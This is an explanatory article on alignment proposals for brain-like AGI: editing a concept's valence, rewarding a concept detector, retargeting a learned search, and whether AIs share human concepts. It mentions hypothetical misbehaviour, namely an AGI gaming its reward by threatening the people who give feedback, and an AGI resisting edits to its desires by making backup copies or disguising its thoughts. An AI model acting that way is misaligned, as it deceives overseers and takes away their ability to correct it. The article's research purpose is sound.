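# Attaching reward directly to a learned concept in a brain-like AGI's world model

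## What is a brain-like AGI, and where would its values come from?

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn on the same principles as a human does within a lifetime. It would start out knowing nothing, build a picture of the world from experience, and acquire desires under the influence of a reward signal that programmers write. As a shortcut to giving such a system good motives, several researchers have proposed finding one of its learned concepts, such as "human flourishing", and attaching reward or value directly to it. The proposal rests on an account, mostly from Steven Byrnes, of how brains come to want things. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, published the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in 2022 and revised much of it in January 2026.

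In the opening post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), Byrnes calls an AI "brain-like" if its code uses algorithmic ingredients similar to those behind human intelligence, whether engineers copied them from the brain or reinvented them. The term does not mean a simulation of a particular person's brain, and it does not require artificial neurons that fire in spikes. Engineers could also leave out anything intelligence doesn't need, since some people born without a sense of smell are highly intelligent, and some born without a cerebellum have jobs and live independently. The AI's motives would not have to be human either. The same learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on its reward signal, and Byrnes expects that engineers who took no special care would end up with an AGI whose motives are unlike any person's.

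No one knows whether anyone will build such a machine. Byrnes puts the probability well above one half and doubts that large language models will reach general intelligence. A researcher sympathetic to Byrnes writes in the magazine Asterisk that many in the field expect language models to get there without continuous learning or a separate built-in world model. If they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain will be of little use to AI safety.

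### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part must learn before it is useful. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he argues that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume must learn first, with the cortex and striatum making up about 80 percent and the cerebellum roughly another 10. He calls these regions the learning subsystem. On this view, the signals they send early in life help the animal no more often than random signals would. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the steering subsystem. It works from birth and contains the species' instincts, such as goosebumps in the cold, hunger, and the unpleasantness of pain.

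Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than the blank slate, because the genome still specifies the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and the learning rates at different ages. Similarly, an engineer chooses the architecture of an artificial neural network, but a network with random weights still produces noise until training begins.

One product of this learning is the world model, a large structure the brain uses to predict and imagine the world. The brain builds it by predicting the next sensory input, comparing the prediction with what arrives, and adjusting the model. The input that arrives serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Over years, the brain learns patterns, then patterns among those patterns, and eventually patterns that represent things like debt and soy sauce. A concept here is a learned pattern in the world model that becomes active when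 the system thinks of a certain kind of thing.

The steering subsystem determines which goals the system ends up pursuing. Human and squirrel cortexes run broadly similar algorithms, yet only the squirrel learns to bury nuts. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes attributes this difference largely to reward. The squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while the human's might reward social status.

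The same post explains why the steering subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will recognise them, so it can't connect those neurons to the escape circuit. The mouse relies instead on a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem, whose wiring the genome specifies.

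### Reward, value and valence

Reinforcement learning is learning from a number that measures how well things are going. In a brain-like AGI, that number would come from the reward function, code that programmers write to do the job of the steering subsystem. Because the system has to make decisions before it receives any reward for them, it also needs a value function, a learned component that scores a thought or plan as good or bad before the system acts on it. This score, which can be positive or negative, is called the valence. A thought with high valence persists and guides action, while one with low valence gives way to the next idea.

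Byrnes gives the example of someone who is cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. The person gets no reward during the thirty seconds on the stairs, because the warmth comes only at the end. The positive valence of the plan keeps them climbing.

Valences change with experience through temporal-difference learning, which in its textbook form is a single line:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the valence of the present state, r is the reward that arrives next, and V′ is the valence of the state that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes V. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between how good things turned out to be and the value function's earlier estimate.

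Suppose "climbing the stairs for the sweater" has valence 0.2, and "pulling the sweater on" has valence 0.8 from earlier cold evenings. Nothing pleasant happens on the stairs, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the new valence of the climb is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.46. If the other numbers stay the same, repeating the climb moves its valence towards 0.72. The rule can also lower valences. If the sweater started to itch, its valence would fall, and the valence of the climb would then fall too. The rule would update a valence that a programmer had typed in by hand in the same way.

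In textbook form the rule looks far too slow for human planning, because value creeps backwards one step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds a step, a person would need something like ten million vacations before learning to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes's answer is that valence attaches to concepts, and concepts last. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so one good lunch can raise the valence of the idea itself. (He also thinks that the brain's value function estimates the next innate reward, whenever it comes, where the textbook version estimates a discounted sum of all future ones. The choice makes little difference to the overall picture.)

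All of this concerns desires, which are learned separately from beliefs about the world. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes two learning algorithms that both run throughout life, one updating beliefs and the other updating desires. When someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, they update a belief, but their desires stay the same. If they try a new activity and find it very pleasant, the second algorithm updates their desires, and they will want to do it again. Belief updates can still change behaviour. For example, a person who learns that the bakery has moved will walk down a different street because they still want the same bread.

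*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses "desire" broadly, to include wanting to get out of debt, craving another cigarette and liking a song. The clean split between beliefs and desires is an assumption about the AGI's design. Byrnes expects two learned structures with many connections between them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects one larger structure that contains both implicitly. In such a system, an engineer could not simply change the desires and leave the beliefs alone.

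### How a hardwired circuit comes to respond to an idea

In Byrnes's account of the brain, the steering subsystem consists of fairly simple fixed circuits that must respond to thoughts, even though a thought is an enormously complicated pattern in a structure that did not exist at birth. He proposes that trained functions, which he calls thought assessors, connect the two. There are perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each one takes the current thought as input and outputs one score, which predicts a particular steering signal, such as the one for sweetness, tears or goosebumps. Together the scores form a scorecard that is short and standardized enough for a hardwired circuit to use. The value function is the thought assessor that predicts valence.

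He illustrates the training of these functions with a slice of cake. Before the first bite, the assessors predict mild pleasure. The taste signal then goes to the cortex, where it feeds the world model, and to the brainstem, where innate circuits respond strongly. Because this response is bigger than the assessors predicted, correction signals change them. The change strengthens the influence of whatever was active in the world model at that moment, including the concept of eating this particular cake. From then on, the concept alone is enough to produce a positive valence. Two years later, the thought of the cake can prompt a plan to get one, even if that means calling the bakery and waiting a week.

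So a crude taste detector has given rise to a desire for a future cake, which it cannot detect. The assessors' prediction stands unless the brainstem has evidence of its own, such as sugar or pain, in which case the brainstem's response can override it.

### How much of this is neuroscience?

Parts of the picture have solid experimental support. According to the Asterisk essay, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. The second, largely innate visual system also exists, as the superior colliculus. In the mouse hypothalamus, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons that help produce a loneliness-like state and the urge to seek company, and David Anderson's at Caltech found a circuit that gates mating. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's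 distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if most of the brain's detailed evolved instructions were in those regions, though a count of cell types is indirect evidence about instincts.

The sharp boundary between the subsystems, the thought assessors, and their placement mostly in the striatum are all Byrnes's hypotheses. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes himself is unsure how mainstream his claims are. The two-part scheme somewhat resembles the "triune brain" model of the 1960s and 1970s, which neuroscientists have since discarded. That model stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that evolutionary story and holds that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

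Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence for learning from scratch. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that cortical control of eye, head and limb movements is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. Different areas of the cortex look enough alike to be running one general algorithm on different inputs. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, whose fine wiring seems to be partly random, so the circuits downstream of them could hardly do anything useful before learning. Byrnes says he is persuaded most by how many other facts the hypothesis has helped him explain, which is a reasonable ground for his own confidence but is hard for an outsider to check.

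The main dissent comes from researchers who think that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and Joshua Tenenbaum's school of computational cognitive science. In an online exchange about *The brain as a universal learning machine*, a critic pointed out that particular cognitive tasks occupy much the same regions in different people, and even in different species. The reply cited ferrets whose brains experimenters had rewired, and blind people whose visual regions learn to process echoes. The critic's observation fits both views, since innate large-scale wiring would send the same inputs to the same places in everyone. The rewiring results are harder to reconcile with a strict modular theory, but they show only that a region can take on a new job, not that it had no innate content to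 begin with.

### Why reward code cannot name a concept

The engineering difficulty remains even if Byrnes is wrong about the cortex, because it arises in any machine that learns its world model from a random start.

A programmer can write code that rewards an AGI for tasting sugar before the system has learned anything. A chemical sensor feeds a known input channel, and one line of code adds to the reward whenever the reading passes a threshold. No sensor detects "human flourishing". The only thing in the machine that could correspond to it is a pattern in the world model, which is still random numbers when the programmer writes the reward function. The pattern will not exist early in training. After long training it may well exist, but it will be spread over some unknown set of units among perhaps trillions of adjustable parameters, and it will have no label because no human put it there.

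Genomes have the same restriction. A gene that gave positive valence to the concept of having many descendants would presumably spread widely, but no gene can target the neurons that will later represent that concept, and some people never form it. The Asterisk essay connects this difficulty with the symbol grounding problem, cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the puzzle of how abstract symbols come to refer to things in the world. People do come to care about abstractions. On Byrnes's account, this happens indirectly, as innate responses to things like faces and voices train assessors that later respond to ideas. An engineer could try to imitate that process, but nobody yet understands the human social drives well enough to copy them. Byrnes lists doing whatever the human supervisor wants among the drives that an AGI programmer might want to install, and adds that no one knows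 how to implement it.

The obvious fallback is to reward something measurable that usually accompanies flourishing, such as smiles or a person's approval. Temporal-difference learning then shifts the system's desires towards whatever the reward code measures. If reward comes from human feedback, a capable enough planner can get more reward by threatening the people who give the feedback. This is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. Byrnes invites readers to write down any reward code for human well-being and promises to explain how an AI could game it.

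Programmers have an advantage over a genome because they can wait until the world model has formed, pause the machine, and look inside before deciding what to connect to its reward or values.

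## How would a concept be wired to reward or value?

Once the world model contains the concept, engineers could connect it to either the value function or the reward code. With a value edit, they would write a high valence for the concept directly into the value function in a single intervention. They could instead leave the value function alone and use a concept reward, changing the reward code so that the system earns reward whenever a concept detector, a function that reads the network's activations, finds the concept active. Byrnes has described both. He worked out the value edit in 2023 as a plan for what he called "mediocre alignment". It was the least bad option he knew of if someone published a working algorithm for dangerous brain-like AGI the next day.

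### Making an AGI love something

Byrnes explains the edit with the example of an impressionable teenager whose hero says that the moon is the best thing there is. The teenager starts gazing at the moon, collects moon-themed trading cards, volunteers when NASA wants astronauts for a lunar trip, and is horrified to hear that a supervillain plans to blow the moon up. The teenager didn't have to be taught each behaviour separately, because raising the valence of the concept "the moon" also raised the valence of thoughts that involve it.

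The moon is a strange thing to value, because it is neither an action someone can take nor a state of the world someone can try to bring about. In *Valence & Normativity*, part of a series on valence, Byrnes therefore treats a concept's valence as a learned rule of thumb. The more a plan or an imagined future involves the moon, the more attractive it seems.

Byrnes thinks an intelligent agent would notice that loving the moon makes no sense, but that noticing this might change nothing. If someone insists that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you can keep asking why, but the answers must eventually reach something that just seems good or bad to you. Private reflection works the same way, because each step is a thought with a valence. If the moon's valence were high enough, the agent's reflections would tend towards plans and philosophies that involve the moon, though Byrnes doesn't claim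 to know which ones.

Applied to an AGI, with "human flourishing" in place of the moon, the plan has five steps:

1. Train the AGI until it has a basic understanding of the world and can make plans. If it has learned from a lot of human language, it will have some concept of human flourishing, because it needs one to understand people who use the phrase.
2. Find the pattern of activity that carries the concept. A crude method is to record which units are active when someone in a video says the words.
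3. Edit the value function so that this pattern receives a very high valence.
4. Let the valences that the AGI learned earlier decay towards zero.
5. Let ordinary learning give new valence to whatever thoughts and habits turn out to serve the edited concept.

Byrnes first considered setting every other valence to zero at once, but the AGI might then neglect to recharge its batteries. An all-knowing planner would see that recharging eventually leads to more human flourishing and would find that combined thought appealing. But a real planner can't trace every chore back to its final purpose, so it needs valences stored on useful habits.

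The temporal-difference rule can store valences for actions that lead to flourishing. Suppose the edit gives flourishing a valence of 5, keeping a to-do list reliably leads to flourishing, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the textbook rule, the valence of keeping the list moves towards 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the valence of buying a notebook for the list moves towards 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. These numbers assume that flourishing keeps its valence of 5 through further learning, which is far from certain.

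Byrnes takes some comfort in a means ending up with less valence than its end, so if the AGI one day reflects on what it cares about, flourishing should still rank highest. But nothing in the code marks the to-do list's 4.5 as derived from flourishing, and the margin in this example is only a tenth. Byrnes admits that the AGI might decide it cares about to-do lists for their own sake.

Byrnes is less worried that the AGI would cheat by altering its own beliefs, for instance by redefining flourishing as another word for hydrogen. A plan to do that is itself a thought, which the AGI's current value function would score badly. Similarly, someone who loves the moon doesn't want to tape a paper circle to the ceiling and believe it is the moon. A commenter objected that people do this sort of thing constantly, citing bodybuilders who inject oil to look muscular. Byrnes replied that such people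 may simply want large arms. His argument works only if the valence is attached to flourishing itself, because an AGI that values the appearance of flourishing can get what it wants without deceiving itself.

### Adding up a thought

Byrnes proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with weights that depend on what the thinker is attending to. For example, the valence of the thought of a teddy bear on the bed combines the valences of that bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things, and things on the bed. If so, editing the valence of one concept could change whole plans that involve it.

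Suppose the AGI is considering whether to design a cheap water filter for a village. In this thought, "human flourishing" has a weight of 0.5, "engineering puzzles" 0.3 and "tedious testing" 0.2. Before the edit, their valences are 0.1, 0.4 and −0.7, so the plan scores

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.7) = 0.03

A week of chess problems scores 0.3, and the AGI plays chess. The edit then raises the valence of flourishing to 5:

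0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.7) = 2.48

The chess problems still score 0.3, because the AGI doesn't associate them with flourishing. Its knowledge of filters is the same as before, but it now prefers to design one. Once the older valences have decayed to zero, designing a filter scores 2.5 and the chess problems score 0.

The sum measures how much a thought involves the concept, not how much good the plan would do. If a plan to print ten million posters about human flourishing gave the concept a weight of 0.8, it would score 4 and beat the water filter. The weight depends heavily on how the AGI pictures its plans. If the concept is active mainly when the AGI imagines people living well, the poster plan will give it little weight.

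A plain sum of valences also gives the wrong result for loss. The thought of a supervillain destroying the moon contains the moon, so the sum would make the thought attractive to someone who loves the moon. Byrnes proposed in 2023 that the thought has two moments, one with the moon and one without, and that the change between them matters, but he left the details open. In the temporal-difference rule, with zero reward and a discount factor of 0.9, going from a state with valence 5 to one with valence 0 gives a prediction error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5.

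In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote the part of *Valence & Normativity* about a related puzzle, which is why people can enjoy the thought of fighting an enemy they hate even though the hated concept is active. He now explains this mostly by innate drives, which can override the value function's estimate. On this account, only the estimate is roughly linear. An AGI without human-like social drives would have no such overrides, so the plan depends heavily on the sketchier answer from 2023.

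One reader complained that Byrnes defends the linear rule by inventing a new concept for each case that doesn't fit, such as "the enemy as an object of my anger", without showing that a suitable concept always exists. Byrnes conceded that he had not justified the rule. He thinks a weaker version, that valence is approximately linear in some circumstances, is enough for his purposes, and he prefers not to publish a fuller theory of concepts because it could speed up AGI. The arithmetic above is therefore a reasonable first model of the edit, but it isn't reliable enough to predict what a real system would do.

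Byrnes makes no prediction about the plan. In 2023 he hoped it might lead to a future much better than the present, and said he had no plan with any chance of leading to an ideal one. By 2025, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he was more pessimistic, chiefly because a concept is a loose bundle of associations that shift as the AGI learns. He has since worked more on motives modelled on human social drives. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he also doubts that anyone can pin down concepts such as corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

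### Paying reward for a concept

With a concept reward, the learning algorithm sets the valences. In his introductory series, Byrnes describes how to build such a reward from a thought assessor. Engineers would show the AGI videos labeled at the moments when a description such as "this leads to human flourishing" applies, and train an assessor to predict the labels from the AGI's thoughts. Then they would stop providing labels, freeze the assessor and use its output as reward while the AGI works.

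Suppose the frozen assessor outputs 0.9 whenever the AGI thinks about the water filter. The thought starts with valence 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and nothing else of value follows. After one update its valence is 0.45, after two it is 0.675, and it keeps approaching 0.9 as long as the reward continues. These updates set the valence, so nobody has to find the right place in the value function or choose a number to put there.

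The reward depends on what the AGI is thinking, whereas most reward functions depend only on what it does or what happens in the world. Byrnes believes that a safe system trained by reinforcement learning needs this kind of reward, though he doesn't think it is enough. Curiosity also rewards a state of mind, but he expects it to make an AGI's motives worse.

If the AGI keeps learning after a value edit, the temporal-difference rule may erode the valence that the engineers wrote, so Byrnes would switch off or limit later updates to desires. With a concept reward, the same rule maintains the valence, but it also shifts the AGI's desires towards whatever the assessor measures, including its mistakes, which reintroduces the risk of specification gaming.

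Engineers could use several assessors at once. Byrnes suggests some for safety, such as "this plan involves me being helpful" and "this plan does not involve deceiving anyone", and perhaps one for the task, such as whether the plan would lead to a better solar panel. He warns against adding up their scores, because a plan that scored 0 on five assessors and 100 on a sixth would beat one that scored 10 on all six. He would apply strongly diminishing returns to each score, or require each to pass a threshold, but he has no settled formula.

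### Retargeting a search

Wentworth reached a similar idea through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. People who proposed complicated alignment schemes often added that good interpretability tools would make their schemes work better. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth suggested using the tools to set the AI's goal directly and dropping the rest of the scheme.

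The strategy, known as "just retarget the search", makes two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly that different minds learning about the same world arrive at many of the same concepts. If this holds, the AI will have an internal concept for a suitable target, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network, a process that can take any goal as input and look for ways to achieve it. Engineers would find the concept and the search, then rewire the search to use the concept as its goal.

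Engineers who followed Byrnes's design would know where the value function is and would only need to find the concept. Wentworth's method requires them to find the search as well. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) proposes a variant in which engineers write the search by hand, so they don't have to find it. They would run it on a world model they had learned to read and give it a concept from that model as its target. To do this, they would need a much better theory of intelligence than anyone had when the post appeared.

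Wentworth expected complications in finding the target, which may be more like composing a description in the AI's own concepts than picking an item from a list. Some targets may also be easier to express than others, and "what the user intends" looked more promising to him than "human values".

If it worked, retargeting would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training gives a system a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. Engineers would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. If either assumption failed, many rival schemes would also fail, and a system without a general search might not be very dangerous anyway.

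### Does a planner need heuristics for its own goal?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that advanced AI would contain the kind of search Wentworth needs. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of the intelligence would then lie in how it came up with those candidates. Changing the rule for choosing among them would not change how the system generates them.

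The two argued over A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes. For each place it might go next, A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, called the heuristic, and it explores the place with the lowest total first. Shah worried that a powerful AI's heuristics would be highly specific to its goal, so anyone who changed the goal would have to replace the heuristics too, and nobody knows how to do that.

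Wentworth replied that a planner can generate heuristics by solving an easier version of its problem. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the exit. If the exit is three squares east and four squares north, the estimate is 5. If the exit moves, the same method gives a new estimate. This heuristic depends on the environment, a maze with walls, but works for any destination. A memorised table of distances to the old exit would be useless after the move. The question is which sort of heuristic training produces.

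Shah then asked what would set the goals. If a network calls its search on one subgoal after another, he argued, engineers need to align the part that picks the subgoals. Wentworth answered that they should retarget only the outermost call, which starts the whole process, and let the search generate its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to rely more on habits tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

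They also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be very unlike a normal human, and pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People take on unfamiliar goals like these all the time. But Wentworth also thought that most people spend most of their time acting out of habit, which is close to Shah's picture. (Wentworth wrote a follow-up the same month, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, because the original had confused many readers.)

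Another commenter supported this point with the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its search would work for other goals, but its rules for judging who is winning wouldn't help it collect as many pawns as possible, and its database of solved endgames would need recomputing. By the same reasoning, a retargeted AI might lose to rivals that had specialised in their goals from the start. One reply was that a system so specialised wouldn't be an AGI. Another was that people may not face such fierce competition, in which case an AI that pursues human values inefficiently could still be good enough.

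Shah's objection also applies to Byrnes's value edit. A brain-like AGI's stored valences are a kind of goal-specific heuristic, since they reflect which habits and intermediate steps have been useful. If engineers let them decay, the AGI loses some competence and must relearn what is useful, but if they keep them, it also keeps its old desires. Byrnes proposes gradual decay to try to manage this tradeoff, but nobody knows how much competence an AGI would lose in the process.

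### Goals selected from existing knowledge

Seth Herd, who also works on alignment, argued in 2024 that these proposals belong to one family, which Herd named "goals selected from learned knowledge". Herd compares the approach to teaching an alien what "kindness" means. Even after seeing many examples of people helping one another, the alien might learn something slightly different, such as a faintly contemptuous idea of charity. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and tell it that this was the concept you meant.

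Herd objects to teaching goals by reward because a reward is only a single number, while a failed prediction of the next input carries detailed information about what happened. A system that learns by prediction should therefore form richer concepts, and choosing one of them as a goal should be easier than building one out of rewards. Engineers still have to identify the concept correctly, and its meaning may change in new situations.

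Herd's family of proposals also includes agents built on language models, which receive their goals as written instructions. A commenter suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward, might also work by selecting goals the model already understands. Herd agreed, and wondered whether "explicit goal selection" would have been a better name. The contrast with reinforcement learning is therefore less sharp, but in Herd's proposals people deliberately choose the concept that becomes the goal, whereas training on ratings may select one that no one intended.

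| Proposal | What engineers change | When | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value edit (Byrnes) | One concept's valence in the value function | Once, after the concept has formed | Beliefs and desires are in separate structures, and engineers can find the concept |
| Concept reward (Byrnes) | The reward code | From the end of labelled training onwards | A detector trained on labelled examples also works on the AGI's own plans |
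| Retargeted search (Wentworth) | The goal of a learned search | Repeatedly, during training | The network contains a search that accepts new goals, and engineers can find both it and the concept |
| Written goal (Herd) | A language-model agent's instructions | When setting up the agent | The agent understands the words as people do and acts on them |

### When to intervene

All these proposals need a system that already understands the target, but such a system may also be able to resist. Late in training, the AGI may have desires of its own, know that engineers intend to replace those desires, and be able to make backup copies or disguise its thoughts.

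An AGI would often have a motive to resist edits to its desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a man who has long campaigned for nuclear disarmament and is offered a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because the campaign would suffer if he stopped caring. An AGI with plans for the distant future could refuse an edit for the same reason. Byrnes considers this a strong default with exceptions, since people are often glad that their desires have changed over the years.

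Byrnes's plan is to train the AGI for maximum ability, and it relies on the AGI grasping human flourishing long before it is willing and able to undermine the engineers. They could try to widen that gap by keeping the AGI in a sealed environment, or by beginning with purely passive training, in which it only predicts what it observes. But Byrnes suspects that an AGI might need some experience in a robot body to learn that the real world is real and videos are not. With such training, the AGI would be acting, and perhaps acquiring desires, before the edit. The training could also put careful developers behind careless ones.

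Herd is more optimistic, because deep networks learn at a fairly predictable rate and engineers can stop training once they have learned a lot. In 2024 Herd judged that language models already understood most of the relevant concepts reasonably well without having developed goals. This is decent evidence that understanding can come first in a system that learns by predicting text, but weaker evidence about a brain-like AGI, which might learn what people value and how to outwit them during the same months of training.

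Wentworth would intervene early and repeatedly, while the search is only partly formed, so that a capable system never pursues the wrong goal. The tools would then have to work on concepts and machinery that are still developing. One commenter pointed out that they would also have to detect deception before the system became good at it. Otherwise engineers might write their chosen goal into a part of the network that no longer controls what the system does.

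## Will the AGI have the concepts that people have?

All of these proposals assume that the AGI's world model contains the target concept in a form engineers can identify, but it might not. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make exactly the same predictions while having completely different internal parts. A machine that learns by predicting its next input could therefore predict as well as a person does without having the person's concepts.

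People do share concepts, though, and seem to need very little teaching. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth compared the baby with a learner that starts out considering every possible rule for sorting pictures into apples and non-apples. If each picture has a million bits, that learner needs about 2 to the power of a million labelled examples. So the baby must already have had something like the concept and only needed to learn the word for it.

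Wentworth's explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which retargeting a search also relies on. Abstractions are summaries that leave out most of the detail. The hypothesis is that different minds converge on the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones people use, and that they mostly consist of information that stays relevant far from where it started.

### Information that is repeated in many places

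Wentworth's example is "daytime". Light levels at different places in a neighbourhood rise and fall together, so if it is bright outside a house, it is very likely bright outside an office there too. "Daytime" is the variable that summarises what these light levels have in common. Statisticians call such a variable latent because a learner infers it rather than observing it directly.

Suppose that day and night are equally likely, and that sensors at a house and an office each read "bright" 95 percent of the time by day and 5 percent by night, with independent errors. With no other information, the chance that the office sensor reads "bright" is 0.5. Someone who sees a "bright" reading at the house should raise that to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Someone who already knows that it is day puts the chance at 0.95 whatever the house sensor reads, because the two readings are independent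 once it is known whether it is day or night.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, generalise this with two conditions. Call the observations X₁ and X₂ and the latent variable Λ. The first condition is mediation, which means that once Λ is known, neither observation carries any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second condition, redundancy, is that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. One unreliable sensor at each building meets this condition only roughly, but a hundred would meet it very well. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is a standard example, since you can work it out from any small chunk of the gas, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

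Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each explains the connection between them with a different latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of computing her variable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it can be computed from either observation alone, so it is part of that shared information and Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of computing hers from his only if she can compute it from either observation.

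The theorem allows for some error. In one worked case, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches almost always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other batch's result, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

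This guarantee may not give an engineer a separate variable for the concept to attach reward to. If Bob's latent variable is the complete log of readings from the house, it contains the information about daytime, but nothing in Bob's head corresponds to daytime in particular. Wentworth and Lorell expect that a learner with limited capacity will tend to represent the natural latent itself, since it is the smallest variable that suffices, but they don't prove this. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says a system could scramble all its inputs, unscramble its outputs, and perform perfectly with apparent noise in between. He suspects that training favours strategies that still work when the data change a little, and that these strategies use natural abstractions. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations.

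### Valuing things that may not exist

Even a learner with excellent concepts may lack one that matches something people value. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth notes that people care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which they infer from what they see and hear. The things they value are therefore latent variables in their own models of the world. People want the strangers to actually be happy, not just to seem happy. In one example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds, asks them to rank the worlds, and concludes that they want to keep mass graves out of the news.

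To satisfy a person's wish, an AI has to know what the relevant variable in the person's world model corresponds to in the world, or in the AI's own world model. This looks manageable for trees, because the pattern occurs in many places and examining one tree helps to predict the next, so even an alien could learn to recognise it. But if someone values the happiness of ghosts, the variable corresponds to nothing. An AI that adopts the person's world model will share the person's mistakes, while an AI with a better model may find that the person's values refer to nothing in it.

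One commenter thought that an AGI would understand perfectly well what people mean by their words. Wentworth replied that the AI must also be motivated by what it understands. This reply is fairly encouraging for the present proposal, which tries to supply that motivation by attaching reward to the concept. Another commenter was less sure that an AGI would understand what people mean, because its concept of a fusion generator might capture the most efficient way to produce fusion but omit the safety features that a person takes for granted.

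### Do separately trained networks learn the same things?

Most of the evidence about whether learners converge on similar representations comes from comparing artificial neural networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text.

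Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They used a vision network to find the ten images most similar to each one, and a language network to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that the two lists share. Better language models scored higher. But *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reran the test and found that one typical pair of networks scored only 0.135. Chance would give about 0.01, so the networks do have something in common, but on average they agree on fewer than two neighbours in ten.

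When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Two networks may pick the same neighbour in a small collection because nothing closer is available. With more items to choose from, the vision network might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language network matches its caption with one about the same model of car. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew, as did image and text networks when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 percent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the newest language models no longer show the steady improvement reported in 2024.

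Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common, and that searching more layers for the best match raises them further. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times and measured how much similarity remained by chance. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One common score, linear CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a score based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

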